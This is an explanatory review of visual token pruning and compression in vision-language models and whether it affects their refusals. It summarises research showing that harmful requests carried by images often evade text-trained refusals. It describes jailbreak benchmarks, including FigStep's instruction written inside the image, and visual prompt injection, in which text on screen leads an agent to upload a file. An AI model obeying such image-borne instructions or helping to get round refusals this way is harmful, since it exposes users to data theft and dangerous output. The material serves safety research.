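# Does Pruning Visual Tokens Change the Safety Behaviour of Multimodal Models?

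## How a vision-language model reads an image and refuses a request

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images or video as input. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for example, can answer questions about a scanned invoice or a holiday photograph. The model converts an image into a long sequence of vectors called visual tokens, each representing one patch of the image or a group of patches. Many methods, known collectively as visual token compression, discard or combine some of these tokens to reduce computation. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, and researchers have recently begun to study whether compression disrupts this behaviour.

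### From pixels to visual tokens

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li et al., 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an old model that compression researchers still use as a test bed. Its design is simple, consisting of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model.

The encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions. It cuts a 336 × 336 pixel image into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). Each patch becomes a vector, and every encoder layer mixes information between the vectors. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) reports 24 layers in the encoder and 32 in the language model of the 7-billion-parameter version. By the last encoder layer, the vector at the position of a street sign also holds some information about the street, so deleting one token does not cleanly delete one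 piece of the scene.

The projector converts the encoder's image features into visual tokens, which are vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for words. In the original LLaVA it was a single matrix **W**, and *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the step as **H** = **W** · **Z**, where **Z** holds the image features and **H** the visual tokens. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network. The language model, Vicuna, then receives the 576 visual tokens, which are its only access to the image, together with the words of the question, and writes its answer one token at a time.

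A short question may be only twenty or thirty text tokens, so the image makes up most of the input. The imbalance is larger in newer designs. In the experiments in *Don't Ask the LLM*, one image takes up to 2,880 visual tokens, and eight frames of video take 2,048.

### Attention weights that sum to one

The language model combines its tokens through attention. At each layer, the position that the model is currently processing produces a query vector *q*. Every position it can draw on supplies a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The weight of token *i* is

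$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where *n* is the number of tokens and *d* the length of the key vectors. The output is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. This way of turning scores into weights is the softmax function. The weights sum to one because the denominator is simply the sum of all the numerators.

Because attention weights sum to 1, removing a token raises the weights of the others. Suppose four tokens have exponentials of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and so weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Deleting the heaviest raises the other three weights to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, although their exponentials haven't changed. In general, deleting tokens whose combined weight is *r* multiplies every remaining weight by 1/(1 − *r*). This applies to text and image tokens alike, so the remaining weights keep their proportions to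 one another at that layer. Those proportions can change in later layers, which compute their queries and keys from outputs that have already changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of how compression affects safety on this arithmetic.

### Where refusals come from

Most refusal training uses text. Developers show a language model harmful requests and reward it for declining them, and they teach it to handle images afterwards or largely separately. For example, the image training data that Liu and colleagues list for LLaVA-1.5 includes visual question answering, reading text in pictures, locating objects and shared chat conversations, and none of these datasets was built to teach refusal.

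Researchers can find traces of this training inside the model. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, use what the field calls a refusal direction. They run a set of harmful text prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the internal activations at the last token of each set, and subtract:

$$d_{\text{ref}} = \mu_{\text{harmless}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

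A new input's position along this line indicates whether the model will treat it as something to refuse. Thirty-two prompts of each kind were enough for a stable estimate.

Refusal also depends on recognising the danger. A typed request states it in words, but when the danger is only in the picture, the model has to identify it there and connect it with its safety training, and that connection is weak. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, searched ten models for neurons that cause refusal. With text, they found 48 to 130 per model, and switching these off lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average. With harmful images, they found zero to nine, and switching those off changed refusal of the same requests by about one point. They also paired harmful images with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the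 activity shown. Refusal ranged from 10% to 93% across models for natural pictures, and from 61% to 100% when the image contained the harmful request as written words. Much of the models' apparent caution about images may therefore come from safety training on text, applied to words they read in the image.

The last source of safety is a filter outside the model, which operators can place in front of it to screen inputs or behind it to screen answers. LLaVAGuard, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, is a separate model of this kind. A filter that receives the original image screens it before any compression. Experiments on a compressed model without filters therefore measure the model's own refusal and recognition, and a deployed product may have further protection.

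### Why images weaken refusal

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMAligner*, compared 972 harmful requests in two forms, one in text alone and one that split the same meaning between text and an image. Across four open models, the refusal rate was on average about 32 percentage points lower for the version with an image. It was 26 points lower in GPT-5.4-mini and 22 points lower in Gemini-3-Flash. To test whether the image version was just harder to understand, the team checked the answers that were not refusals. Between 83% and 98% of them, depending on the model, still engaged with the harmful intent, so few came from misreading the request. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found in six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, that safety training on text does not automatically extend to harmful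 intent conveyed by images.

The usual explanation is that image tokens and text tokens occupy somewhat different regions of the model's internal space, and refusal training shaped the text region. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) reports that models with a wider gap between image and text tokens give less safe answers, and traces the gap to the stage of training that first joins the encoder and language model. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) attributes the problem to individual tokens, reporting that visual tokens lay further from the model's "unsafe" concepts when an attack succeeded than when it failed.

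Those two findings are correlations. *MMAligner* intervened directly, pushing the models' internal states for image inputs across a refusal boundary estimated from text. The models then refused even harmless requests. So they can still refuse when an image is present, but most harmful image inputs do not trigger a refusal. A written safety instruction closes only part of the gap between text and images. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), a reasoning model given such an instruction, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, complied 2% of the time when the harmful request was in the text and 21% when it was in the image.

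Adding an image can strengthen refusal as well as weaken it. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached an empty white picture to harmful and harmless text requests in 22 model settings. Refusal clearly rose in ten settings and clearly fell in seven. With the picture attached, the "Clean" checkpoint of LLaVA-1.5 released with the safety dataset VLGuard refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%.

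The blank-image team says its results refute the conclusion of Li and colleagues that refusal depends primarily on the text query, but the two studies are more compatible than that claim suggests. Li's team chose requests that models refuse very reliably as text, which leaves little room for an image to show an effect. It also found that Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often when any image is attached. Plausibly, the text supplies most of the evidence of harm, while the mere presence of an image changes how much evidence the model needs to refuse.

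In the blank-image experiments, blocking MiMo-VL-7B-RL's attention to the image tokens raised its refusal of harmful requests from 67.9% to 96.0%, slightly above its text-only level, so the blank image had lowered refusal through attention to those tokens. The number of tokens mattered little, since a blank image of 194 tokens shifted Qwen3-VL-2B about as much as one of 770. These images were smaller, not pruned, but the results give some reason to expect that *which* tokens a method removes will matter more than how many.

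### Three behaviours that compression might change

"Safety" covers at least three things here: refusing harmful requests, recognising harmful content (for instance, mentioning the fight when a user asks what happens in a video), and ignoring injected instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that the model processes, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studies the visual kind, in which the instruction appears on the screen an agent is using, perhaps in a pop-up or an email. The paper points out that most guard models aim to stop harmful content such as bomb-making instructions, whereas an injected task can look like ordinary office work, such as finding a file and uploading it.

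A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The *MMAligner* results show recognition without refusal. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports the opposite failure, in which models declined to answer questions about pictures. Suppressing the internal refusal signal restored answers that generally matched the image, so the visual information had been available.

Losing a token can affect each behaviour differently, depending on whether the token carried the attack, the warning sign or neutral context. If the lost tokens covered a harmful instruction written in the image, the model may no longer be able to read it, so compliance falls even though the model's judgement is no better. If they covered the one object that made an innocent-looking question dangerous, the model may answer instead of refusing, and may leave the object out when it describes the scene. Tokens from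 a bare wall carry little meaning, but removing them raises the attention weights on the remaining tokens. Losing the words of an injected instruction protects the user, but if the model loses only the frame that marks those words as an advertisement, it could miss the cue that they came from a third party.

### Benchmarks and judges

Most of the evidence on refusal comes from jailbreak benchmarks. A jailbreak is an input built to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful test inputs on which the model complies, so lower is safer. Five names recur:

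- MM-SafetyBench pairs harmful requests with related images, which may be generated pictures, written words or both, across 13 risk scenarios.
- FigStep places the harmful instruction inside the image as written text.
- JailBreakV-28K combines jailbreak prompts developed for text models with various images, including blank ones and random noise.
- HADES conveys the harm through generated pictures, written words and finely altered pixels, singly or combined.
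- SafeBench is a name shared by more than one collection of harmful requests for multimodal models, so its results need reading with the version in mind.

An evaluator then has to decide whether each answer counts as compliance. A simple way is to search for stock phrases of refusal such as "I cannot". The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searches for 30 such phrases and counts an answer of at least ten characters as a successful attack if it contains none of them. Keyword matching can miss a refusal in unusual words, and it can mistake compliance for refusal when a stock phrase appears in a harmful answer. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a missed refusal in which a model was asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent and wrote a warning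 to parents instead. Keyword matching scored the warning as a successful attack. This matters for compression because a method that changed only the wording of refusals would appear to make the model less safe.

The alternative is to have another language model judge the answer. Such judges can recognize paraphrases but disagree with each other. For one text-only attack, Davis and colleagues obtained success rates from 6% to 88% by changing only the judge. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, tends to label safe answers as unsafe. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), one version agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five errors were safe answers that it counted as compliance. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found many such errors with Llama Guard, while a GPT judge made fewer but agreed less with people overall.

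Attack success rates from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, even within a single study, because the benchmarks can use different judges. Wang and colleagues judge responses with GPT-4o-mini for MM-SafetyBench, keywords followed by GPT-4o-mini for FigStep, and Llama Guard for JailBreakV-28K. Comparing a model with and without compression is more reliable, provided the judge stays the same and compression does not produce a kind of answer that the judge scores inaccurately.

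Pruning visual tokens might well change a model's safety behaviour. A model that has lost much of the image may give a confused or irrelevant reply, which is neither a refusal nor real help to an attacker. Azulay and colleagues grade such replies separately, as "misunderstanding", and had three model judges grade 3,975 answers. The judges were unanimous on 84.3% of them. The most common disagreement, in 35.4% of the cases where they split, was over whether the answer was a misunderstanding or full compliance.

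## How pruning, merging and compression choose which image tokens to keep

Visual token compression methods differ mainly in where they remove tokens and how they choose which ones to remove. Both affect which parts of an image the model can still use when it answers.

### What a shorter sequence saves

Part of a language model's work treats each token separately, for instance turning it into a query, a key and a value. This work grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Attention compares tokens with one another, so doubling the sequence quadruples that part. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the operations in one layer as

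$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

where *n* is the number of tokens, *d* the length of the model's internal vectors and *m* the width of the small network that follows attention in each layer. Only the middle term contains the square of *n*.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, *d* is 4,096 and *m* is 11,008. Suppose the input has 576 visual tokens and 60 text tokens. If token pruning, which discards visual tokens, removes 75% of them, 144 remain and the retention rate (the share of visual tokens kept) is 25%.

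| | All tokens | After 75% pruning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sequence | 636 | 204 | 68% |
| Attention term, operations per layer | 3.3 billion | 0.3 billion | 90% |
| Other two terms | 100.0 billion | 32.1 billion | 68% |
| Total per layer | 103.3 billion | 32.4 billion | 69% |

The quadratic attention term is only 3% of the total here, though papers on compression often stress it. With these dimensions, it exceeds the other two terms combined only above 19,200 tokens, which long videos reach but single images rarely do.

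Pruning reduces running time by less than it reduces the operation count. Wang and colleagues tested TRIM, a 2024 pruning method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B with one RTX 4090 graphics card. Computation fell by 75%, from 8.79 to 2.22 trillion operations, while latency fell by 41%, from 94.29 to 55.90 milliseconds. The image encoder still has to process every patch, which probably explains some of the gap. Memory use hardly changed, falling from 14.66 GB to 14.51 GB, because the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model alone take up about 14 GB.

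Most of the time saved comes before the answer begins. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024), who introduced TRIM in *Less is More*, estimated that it cuts the wait for the first token from 59.1 to 19.4 milliseconds on an older V100 card, but the time for each later token only from 17.6 to 17.3 milliseconds. A service that returns one-word labels therefore gains proportionally more than one that writes long descriptions.

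### Three places to remove tokens

A method can shorten the sequence of image tokens inside the image encoder, between the encoder and the language model, or between two layers of the language model.

Only compression inside the encoder reduces the encoder's own computation. *LLaVA-UHD v4* (Fang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) adds a module after the sixth encoder layer that combines each 2 × 2 block of patches into one, so the remaining layers process a quarter as many. This cut the encoder's computation by 55.8% and matched the average accuracy of a version that compressed only after the encoder. The change required training. Because the encoder's later layers were already adapted to a particular kind of input, the team initialised the new module with weights copied from the layer before it.

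Methods most commonly remove image tokens between the encoder and the language model, so every language-model layer processes only the shorter sequence. Pruning after the first few layers instead lets the text tokens first take in information from the whole image, and it saves almost as much computation. In the example above, pruning after layer 2 of 32 saves 64% of the language model's computation, compared with 69% for pruning before layer 1.

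| Method | Where it removes tokens | How it chooses | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMe (2023) | Inside the encoder | Merges the most similar pairs | None |
| PruMerge (2024) | After the encoder | Keeps tokens with high encoder attention, merges the rest into them | Optional |
| FasterVLM (2024), HiPrune (2025) | After the encoder | Encoder attention | None |
| VisionZip (2025) | After the encoder | Encoder attention, then merging of the remainder | Optional |
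| DivPrune (2025) | After the encoder | Keeps tokens that differ most from one another | None |
| TRIM (2024) | After the encoder | Similarity to the question | Optional |
| FastV (2024) | At one language-model layer | Attention received | None |
| SparseVLM, PyramidDrop (2025) | At several language-model layers | Attention from the text | None needed |
| MQT-LLaVA (2024), LLaVA-Mini (2025) | Before the language model | Trained query vectors | Required |
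| LLaVA-UHD v4 (2026) | Inside the encoder and after it | Merges neighbouring patches | Required |

### FastV, step by step

Chen and colleagues introduced FastV in March 2024. It is now mostly a baseline for newer work, but it shows clearly how pruning works. The team measured attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 image-text pairs. In the first two layers, an average visual token received about half as much attention as an average token of the system prompt, the general instructions at the start of the input. In the next 30 layers, it received only 0.21% as much as an average system prompt token. The team concluded that the model could do without many visual tokens after layer 2.

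FastV has two settings, the layer *K* at which it prunes and the percentage *R* of visual tokens that it removes. It works as follows:

1. Run the first *K* layers on all tokens.
2. For each visual token, average the attention it receives from all other tokens.
3. Rank the visual tokens by this average and delete the lowest *R*%.
4. Run the remaining layers on the surviving visual tokens and all of the text.

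Suppose six visual tokens come from a photograph of a kitchen, with *K* = 2 and *R* = 50%. The scores below are invented.

| Token | Mainly covers | Average attention | Rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wall | 0.004 | 6 | Deleted |
| 2 | Window | 0.011 | 4 | Deleted |
| 3 | Knife | 0.019 | 2 | Kept |
| 4 | Hand | 0.027 | 1 | Kept |
| 5 | Table | 0.008 | 5 | Deleted |
| 6 | Floor | 0.015 | 3 | Kept |

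From layer 3 onwards, only tokens 3, 4 and 6 represent the picture. The tokens were ranked before the model generated any text, and later layers cannot recover token 2 if the answer turns out to depend on whether the window is open. Some information about the window may survive, because the encoder had already mixed information between patches and the text tokens could attend to token 2 in the first two layers.

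In a conversation, the best tokens for the first question may be the wrong ones for the second. *How Much Can We Prune?* (Cho, Borse and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a system called SparseVILA. Its developers searched for the tokens that best preserved the full model's answer to a given question, and found that those tokens worked less well in later turns.

On four captioning and question-answering benchmarks, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 69.8 with all its visual tokens. With FastV at *K* = 2, the average was 69.7 at 50% pruning, 67.1 at 75% and 55.2 at 90%. The attention ranking explains only part of this performance. When Chen and colleagues deleted a random half of the visual tokens at the same layer, scores were at most 1.7 points lower than with the attention ranking.

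FastV also refers to more than one scoring rule. The original scores each image token by the average attention it receives from all other tokens, including visual ones. Cho and colleagues' versions for two newer models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, use only the attention from the last text token. Two papers can therefore report results for "FastV" at the same retention rate even though they kept different parts of the image.

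### Choosing by relevance to the question

Text-guided selection keeps the visual tokens that score highest for relevance to the user's text. TRIM does this before the language model starts. CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and its training gave matching pictures and captions similar vectors. TRIM computes the cosine similarity between the question's vector and each image token, and converts the similarities to weights with a softmax. It then keeps the tokens whose weights are unusually high, using a standard test for statistical outliers:

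$$\text{weight} > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the weights fall. Finally, TRIM averages the rejected tokens into one extra token and appends it. The number of tokens kept varies with the image and question, and in Song and colleagues' tests it averaged 123 of 576, or 21%. Wang and colleagues instead kept a fixed 25% to compare methods.

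Other methods in this family take their scores from the language model. PyramidDrop removes tokens in several stages, each time keeping those most relevant to the last token of the instruction. SparseVLM also uses attention between the text and the image. FastV also belongs to this family, although its original score includes attention from other visual tokens.

All of these methods tend to discard the parts of the image the user did not ask about. That works well for "What colour is the car?", but with "What is happening here?", which doesn't refer to anything specific in the picture, the method has little basis for choosing which tokens to keep.

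Relevance scores from inside a language model also have flaws. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, found that the tokens kept after the second layer clustered at the bottom of the image, whatever the question. Models read an image row by row, so the bottom rows are closest to the final text token, which tends to attend to nearby positions. Deeper in the model, text and image information become mixed, and the text token is a less reliable guide to what matters. Pruning preserved the area around a wallet when the question was whether the wallet was open, but lost the relevant tokens for a similar question about a blue umbrella.

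Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of the scoring rule by replacing PyramidDrop's attention from the text with attention among the visual tokens, while keeping the pruning layers and retention rates the same. With an average of 192 visual tokens left in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image-only version did better on all four benchmarks, and its lead generally grew at 128 and 64 tokens. This is good evidence against scoring tokens by attention from the text, a common form of text guidance, but it doesn't cover other forms such as TRIM, which compares text and image before the language model mixes them.

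### Choosing from the image alone

Vision-centric selection scores tokens without using the question, so a model can reuse one selection for a whole conversation. CLIP's image encoder has an extra token that summarises the image, and FasterVLM keeps the patches this token attends to most. HiPrune uses attention at several depths of the encoder. VisionZip keeps the tokens that receive the most attention and merges the rest into a few tokens that represent the context.

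These methods lose whatever the encoder scores as unimportant. Wang and colleagues report that selective methods mostly discard background. This is often harmless, but a small object at the edge of a busy scene can also receive a low score.

DivPrune, from 2025, selects tokens for variety instead of importance. The version that Cho and colleagues wrote for Gemma 4 starts with one distinctive token and repeatedly adds the one that differs most from its closest match among those already chosen. It may keep only one or two of twenty patches of clear sky. The method removes repetition well, but a large, uniform object can lose most of its tokens even if it is the subject of the picture, while an odd-looking patch of background stays.

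Selection rules can also serve purposes other than accuracy. For example, *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) examines compression as a defence against jailbreaks.

### Merging, pooling and learned queries

Token merging combines several visual tokens into one. ToMe, published in 2023 for image classifiers, divides the tokens into two groups, finds each token's closest match in the other group, and averages the most similar pairs. It repeats this as the image passes through the encoder. PruMerge uses encoder attention to pick representative tokens, then assigns each remaining token to the most similar representative and averages each cluster.

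Merging keeps a contribution from every region, but averaging can make details very faint. If a cluster averages nine patches of wall and one patch of small print with equal weights, the print contributes a tenth of the resulting vector.

Pooling similarly combines neighbouring patches, but on a fixed grid and regardless of their content. It loses fine detail evenly across the picture, which matters most for small text. Song and colleagues compared ways of reducing LLaVA-1.5-7B to 21% of its visual tokens without retraining. On MMBench, a general test of visual understanding, the model scored 64.3 with all its tokens, 64.1 with TRIM's selection, 61.3 with pooling and 59.3 with random selection.

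Many newer models use pixel unshuffle, a form of pooling that loses less detail than averaging. It joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end, and a trained network then shrinks the long vector to normal size. The network can learn which details to preserve, whereas an average treats all four patches alike.

Learned-query compression summarises all the visual tokens using a small set of trained query vectors. Each query attends to the whole image and returns a weighted sum of the visual tokens. MQT-LLaVA trains with varying numbers of queries, so an operator can choose how many to use after training. LLaVA-Mini passes a single visual token to the language model, but first mixes information from the full image into the text tokens. Its nominal pruning ratio of 99.8% therefore overstates how much image information it discards.

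In Wang and colleagues' tests on four general benchmarks, LLaVA-Mini averaged 64.60, about the same as the 64.46 of LLaVA-1.5-7B with all its image tokens. MQT-LLaVA averaged 57.45 at a pruning ratio of 99.3%, which leaves four tokens.

Each query draws on the whole image, so the output no longer has an obvious layout and the model must learn where things are. Fang and colleagues think this is why queries did worse than pixel unshuffle in their comparison, averaging 64.8 against 71.7 when both reduced the number of tokens fourfold. At sixteenfold compression and with twice as much training data, the scores were 70.4 and 70.8, so the gap seems to shrink with enough training.

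### Compression that the model was trained with

Qwen-VL models combine each 2 × 2 block of patches before the language model receives them, and Gemma 4 has a pooling stage in the same position. The language model was trained on images in this form, and operators cannot normally switch off the built-in compression. FastV or DivPrune, by contrast, can be added to a finished model in an afternoon, and the model then receives kinds of input it was never trained on.

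Built-in merging changes what a retention rate means. In one example from Cho and colleagues, a document page occupies 945 visual tokens in Qwen3-VL after merging, so the encoder started with about 3,780 patches. Keeping 20% of the tokens leaves 189, or one for every 20 patches. The same retention rate on LLaVA-1.5, which has no such merging, leaves one for every five. Qwen3-VL uses a compressed image even in full-token inference, meaning a run with no visual tokens removed.

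Any refusal training with images that Qwen-VL models received used merged tokens, so their built-in merging is less likely to disturb refusals than a pruning step added after training.

Training can repair some of the accuracy lost to pruning. LLaVA's MMBench score rose from 64.4 to 67.4 when Song and colleagues applied TRIM during instruction tuning rather than only to the finished model. *VisionTrim* (2026), which tests pruning to as few as one visual token, reports that light fine-tuning on a tenth of LLaVA-1.5's training data helped more when fewer tokens remained.

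### Frames first, then tokens

A video of *T* frames produces *T* times as many patches as one image of the same size, as Jin, Liu and colleagues note in *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field. Xu and colleagues cite LongVA, which turns 2,000 frames into more than 200,000 visual tokens. In a language model with the dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention over that many tokens would need about ten times as many operations as the rest of the model.

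For video, the first reduction usually happens before any image processing, when the system samples frames. If it takes eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are about 75 seconds apart. An event lasting 20 seconds can easily fall between two of them, and no token-selection rule can recover it because the encoder never received the frames that showed it.

Other methods use the similarity between successive video frames. If a patch of wall looks the same for a minute, one token can represent it throughout. PruneVid and HoliTom both merge similar tokens without any training. PruneVid also takes the question into account, while HoliTom ignores it and combines similarity with attention scores. Both are more likely to keep what stays on screen or changes a lot, so they can easily lose a brief, small change against a steady background.

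Video is often repetitive enough that pruning barely reduces accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that Video-LLaVA's average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks was 48% with all its visual tokens and 49% with half of them removed. Song and colleagues pruned more aggressively with TRIM. On one of those benchmarks, TRIM cut the wait for the first word from 476 to 77 milliseconds but lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 67.9%.

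### How far tokens can be cut

Many published results come from LLaVA models, which Cho and colleagues consider too old to represent current models. In 2026 they tested 14 existing methods on Qwen3-VL-4B and 13 on Gemma 4 E4B, using 900 images from nine benchmarks. They also asked how well pruning could do if computing time were unlimited.

For each image, a stronger model, GPT-5.6-SOL, wrote about 34 questions with answers. A search program started with no visual tokens. At each step, it tried every remaining token and added the one that most raised the tested model's probability of giving the right answers to a random sample of those questions. The tested model then used the final selection to answer different questions, taken from the benchmarks.

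On a subset of 180 images, with 20% of image tokens kept, the best existing method preserved 83.5% of Qwen3-VL's full-token performance, while the tokens chosen by search preserved 96.2%. When the team removed generated questions that resembled the test questions and searched again, the figure was still 91.4%. Much of the accuracy loss in current methods therefore comes from choosing the wrong tokens, not from keeping too few. The search preserved 89% of performance with 10% of tokens kept and 79% with 5%. It is far too slow for normal use, taking about half an hour per image on an H100 processor.

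The ranking of existing methods depended on the model. Averaged over retention rates from 5% to 30%, FastV scored about 2 points lower on Qwen3-VL than a control that kept tokens at even intervals, but nearly 8 points higher than the control on Gemma 4. The best existing method on Qwen3-VL was FLoC, which ignores the question and chooses tokens so that every part of the image is represented by a similar token. On Gemma 4 it was MustDrop, which prunes inside the language model using attention from the question. A result for one pairing of method and model is therefore weak evidence about other pairings.

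An even simpler baseline is to shrink the image before the model receives it. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels and about a quarter of the tokens, which also reduces the encoder's computation. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, compared this with four compression methods on Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that accepts images of varying size. At a 75% reduction, shrinking the image preserved an average of 91.0% of performance across eight benchmarks, while FastV, VisionZip, PruMerge+ and DART preserved between 82.7% and 84.9%.

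Liao and colleagues attribute this result to the many benchmark questions that need only a rough view of the image. They split the questions into an easy group, which the model answered correctly with the smaller image, and a hard group, which it got wrong. At the same 75% reduction, the four compression methods averaged 85% to 87% on the easy group and 50% to 54% on the hard one. Because the model got every hard question wrong with the smaller image, the scores on that group also show what token selection can add. On charts, downsampling lost its advantage under stronger compression. With 89% of tokens removed, it scored 24.8 on ChartQA, compared with 48.4 for VisionZip.

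Pruning works less well in models that generate text by diffusion, which start from a masked answer and fill it in over repeated passes. In *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) pruned image tokens in such models at the first pass. When they kept 25% of the tokens, LLaDA-V retained 64% to 87% of its performance, depending on the pruning method. Some methods did not save time. For example, FastV made another diffusion model, LaViDa-Dream, 47% slower when half the tokens were kept.

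Scores fall more on tasks that combine several details than on simple recognition. In Liao and colleagues' tests at a 75% token reduction, Qwen2-VL's score on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, fell from 88.4 to between 84.5 and 87.2. Its score on MMStar, which includes reasoning about images, fell from 57.1 to between 44.6 and 48.0, and its score on ChartQA fell from 81.6 to between 52.7 and 66.9. To answer a question about a chart, a model may need two bars, their labels and the scale, and losing any one of these can make the answer wrong.

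A model's score on a reasoning benchmark can stay stable even when pruning removes visual information that the model needs for other tasks. When FastV removed 90% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens after layer 2, the model's score on the Nocaps captioning benchmark fell from 99.8 to 72.1, but its accuracy on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, went from 34.8% to 35.0%. The model was probably making little use of the MMMU images even before pruning. Average accuracy can also stay the same when some answers change from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

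## Answers that change while average accuracy holds

*Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often individual answers change when the average score barely moves. The team compared models before and after acceleration on about 250,000 questions from ten benchmarks, using eight acceleration methods. Five reduce visual tokens, and three use quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The four base models were LLaVA-1.5, its higher-resolution successor LLaVA-Next, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. The team tested token reduction only on the two LLaVA models, because the Qwen models already have built-in compression.

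### Two ratios

The divergence ratio (DR) is the share of questions on which the accelerated model gives a different answer from the original model, whether or not either answer is correct. The negative divergence ratio (NDR) is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly and the accelerated model answers wrongly. For *N* questions, where $y_i$ is the original model's answer to question *i* and $\hat{y}_i$ the accelerated model's:

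$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i] \qquad \text{NDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i \text{ correct and } \hat{y}_i \text{ wrong}]$$

With all its visual tokens, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 60.30 over the ten benchmarks. Token reduction had these effects:

| Method | Visual tokens | Drop in average score | Answers changed (DR) | Right to wrong (NDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
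| FastV | Half removed after layer 3 | 0.69 | 7.00% | 2.14% |
| PyramidDrop | Removed in stages at layers 8, 16 and 24 | 0.54 | 9.91% | 2.87% |
| SparseVLM | 192 kept | 0.78 | 12.22% | 3.59% |
| VisionZip | 192 kept | 0.76 | 13.80% | 4.07% |
| HiRED | 20% kept | 0.56 | 18.23% | 5.29% |

HiRED uses attention to divide a token budget among the parts of a high-resolution image. It lowered the average score less than FastV did but changed more than twice as many answers. Each method ran at settings from its own paper, and FastV's were much milder, so this comparison doesn't show that FastV is more stable.

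The abstract reports that accelerated models changed up to 20% of their answers. This is roughly the highest average across benchmarks, and the share is much higher on some individual benchmarks. HiRED changed 42.58% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. The abstract also reports that up to 6.5% "of these changes" were from correct to incorrect, but that figure is a share of all questions. Correct-to-incorrect changes made up about 29% of all changed answers for HiRED and 31% for FastV.

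The TextVQA result needs some caution because AWQ and GPTQ, two quantization methods that keep every visual token, changed 45% and 46% of LLaVA-1.5's answers on the same benchmark. HiRED, AWQ and GPTQ also all raised the score, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. It would be odd for such different methods to improve reading by nearly the same amount. A difference in prompts or software between these runs and the baseline would explain the pattern better, and it could also have inflated HiRED's figures on other benchmarks.

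### How gains hide losses

The fall in accuracy equals the share of answers that become wrong minus the share that become right. On GQA, a set of 12,578 questions about photographs, PyramidDrop lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by 1.87 points, from 61.92% to 60.05%. It turned 4.72% of answers from right to wrong (the negative divergence ratio), so 4.72 − 1.87 = 2.85% must have gone from wrong to right. In total, 11.34% of answers changed (the divergence ratio). The remaining 3.77% changed without affecting the score, mostly from one wrong answer to another.

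| Effect of PyramidDrop on GQA | Share | Questions (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 4.72% | 594 |
| Wrong to right | 2.85% | 358 |
| Changed, same score | 3.77% | 474 |
| Unchanged | 88.66% | 11,152 |

After pruning, the model got 594 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, but newly correct answers offset many of these, so the drop in accuracy reflects a net loss of only about 235. On MMMU, a college-level benchmark, PyramidDrop raised accuracy by one point even though 2.33% of the answers went from right to wrong.

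Newly right answers do little to make up for newly wrong ones when someone relies on the model for particular cases. A hospital that has checked a model on a set of known scans, for example, needs it to keep getting those scans right. An operator also can't learn which cases one pruning method will break by testing a different method. Sun and colleagues compared the questions that each method broke on LLaVA-1.5 and found little overlap between most pairs of methods.

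### Substance and wording

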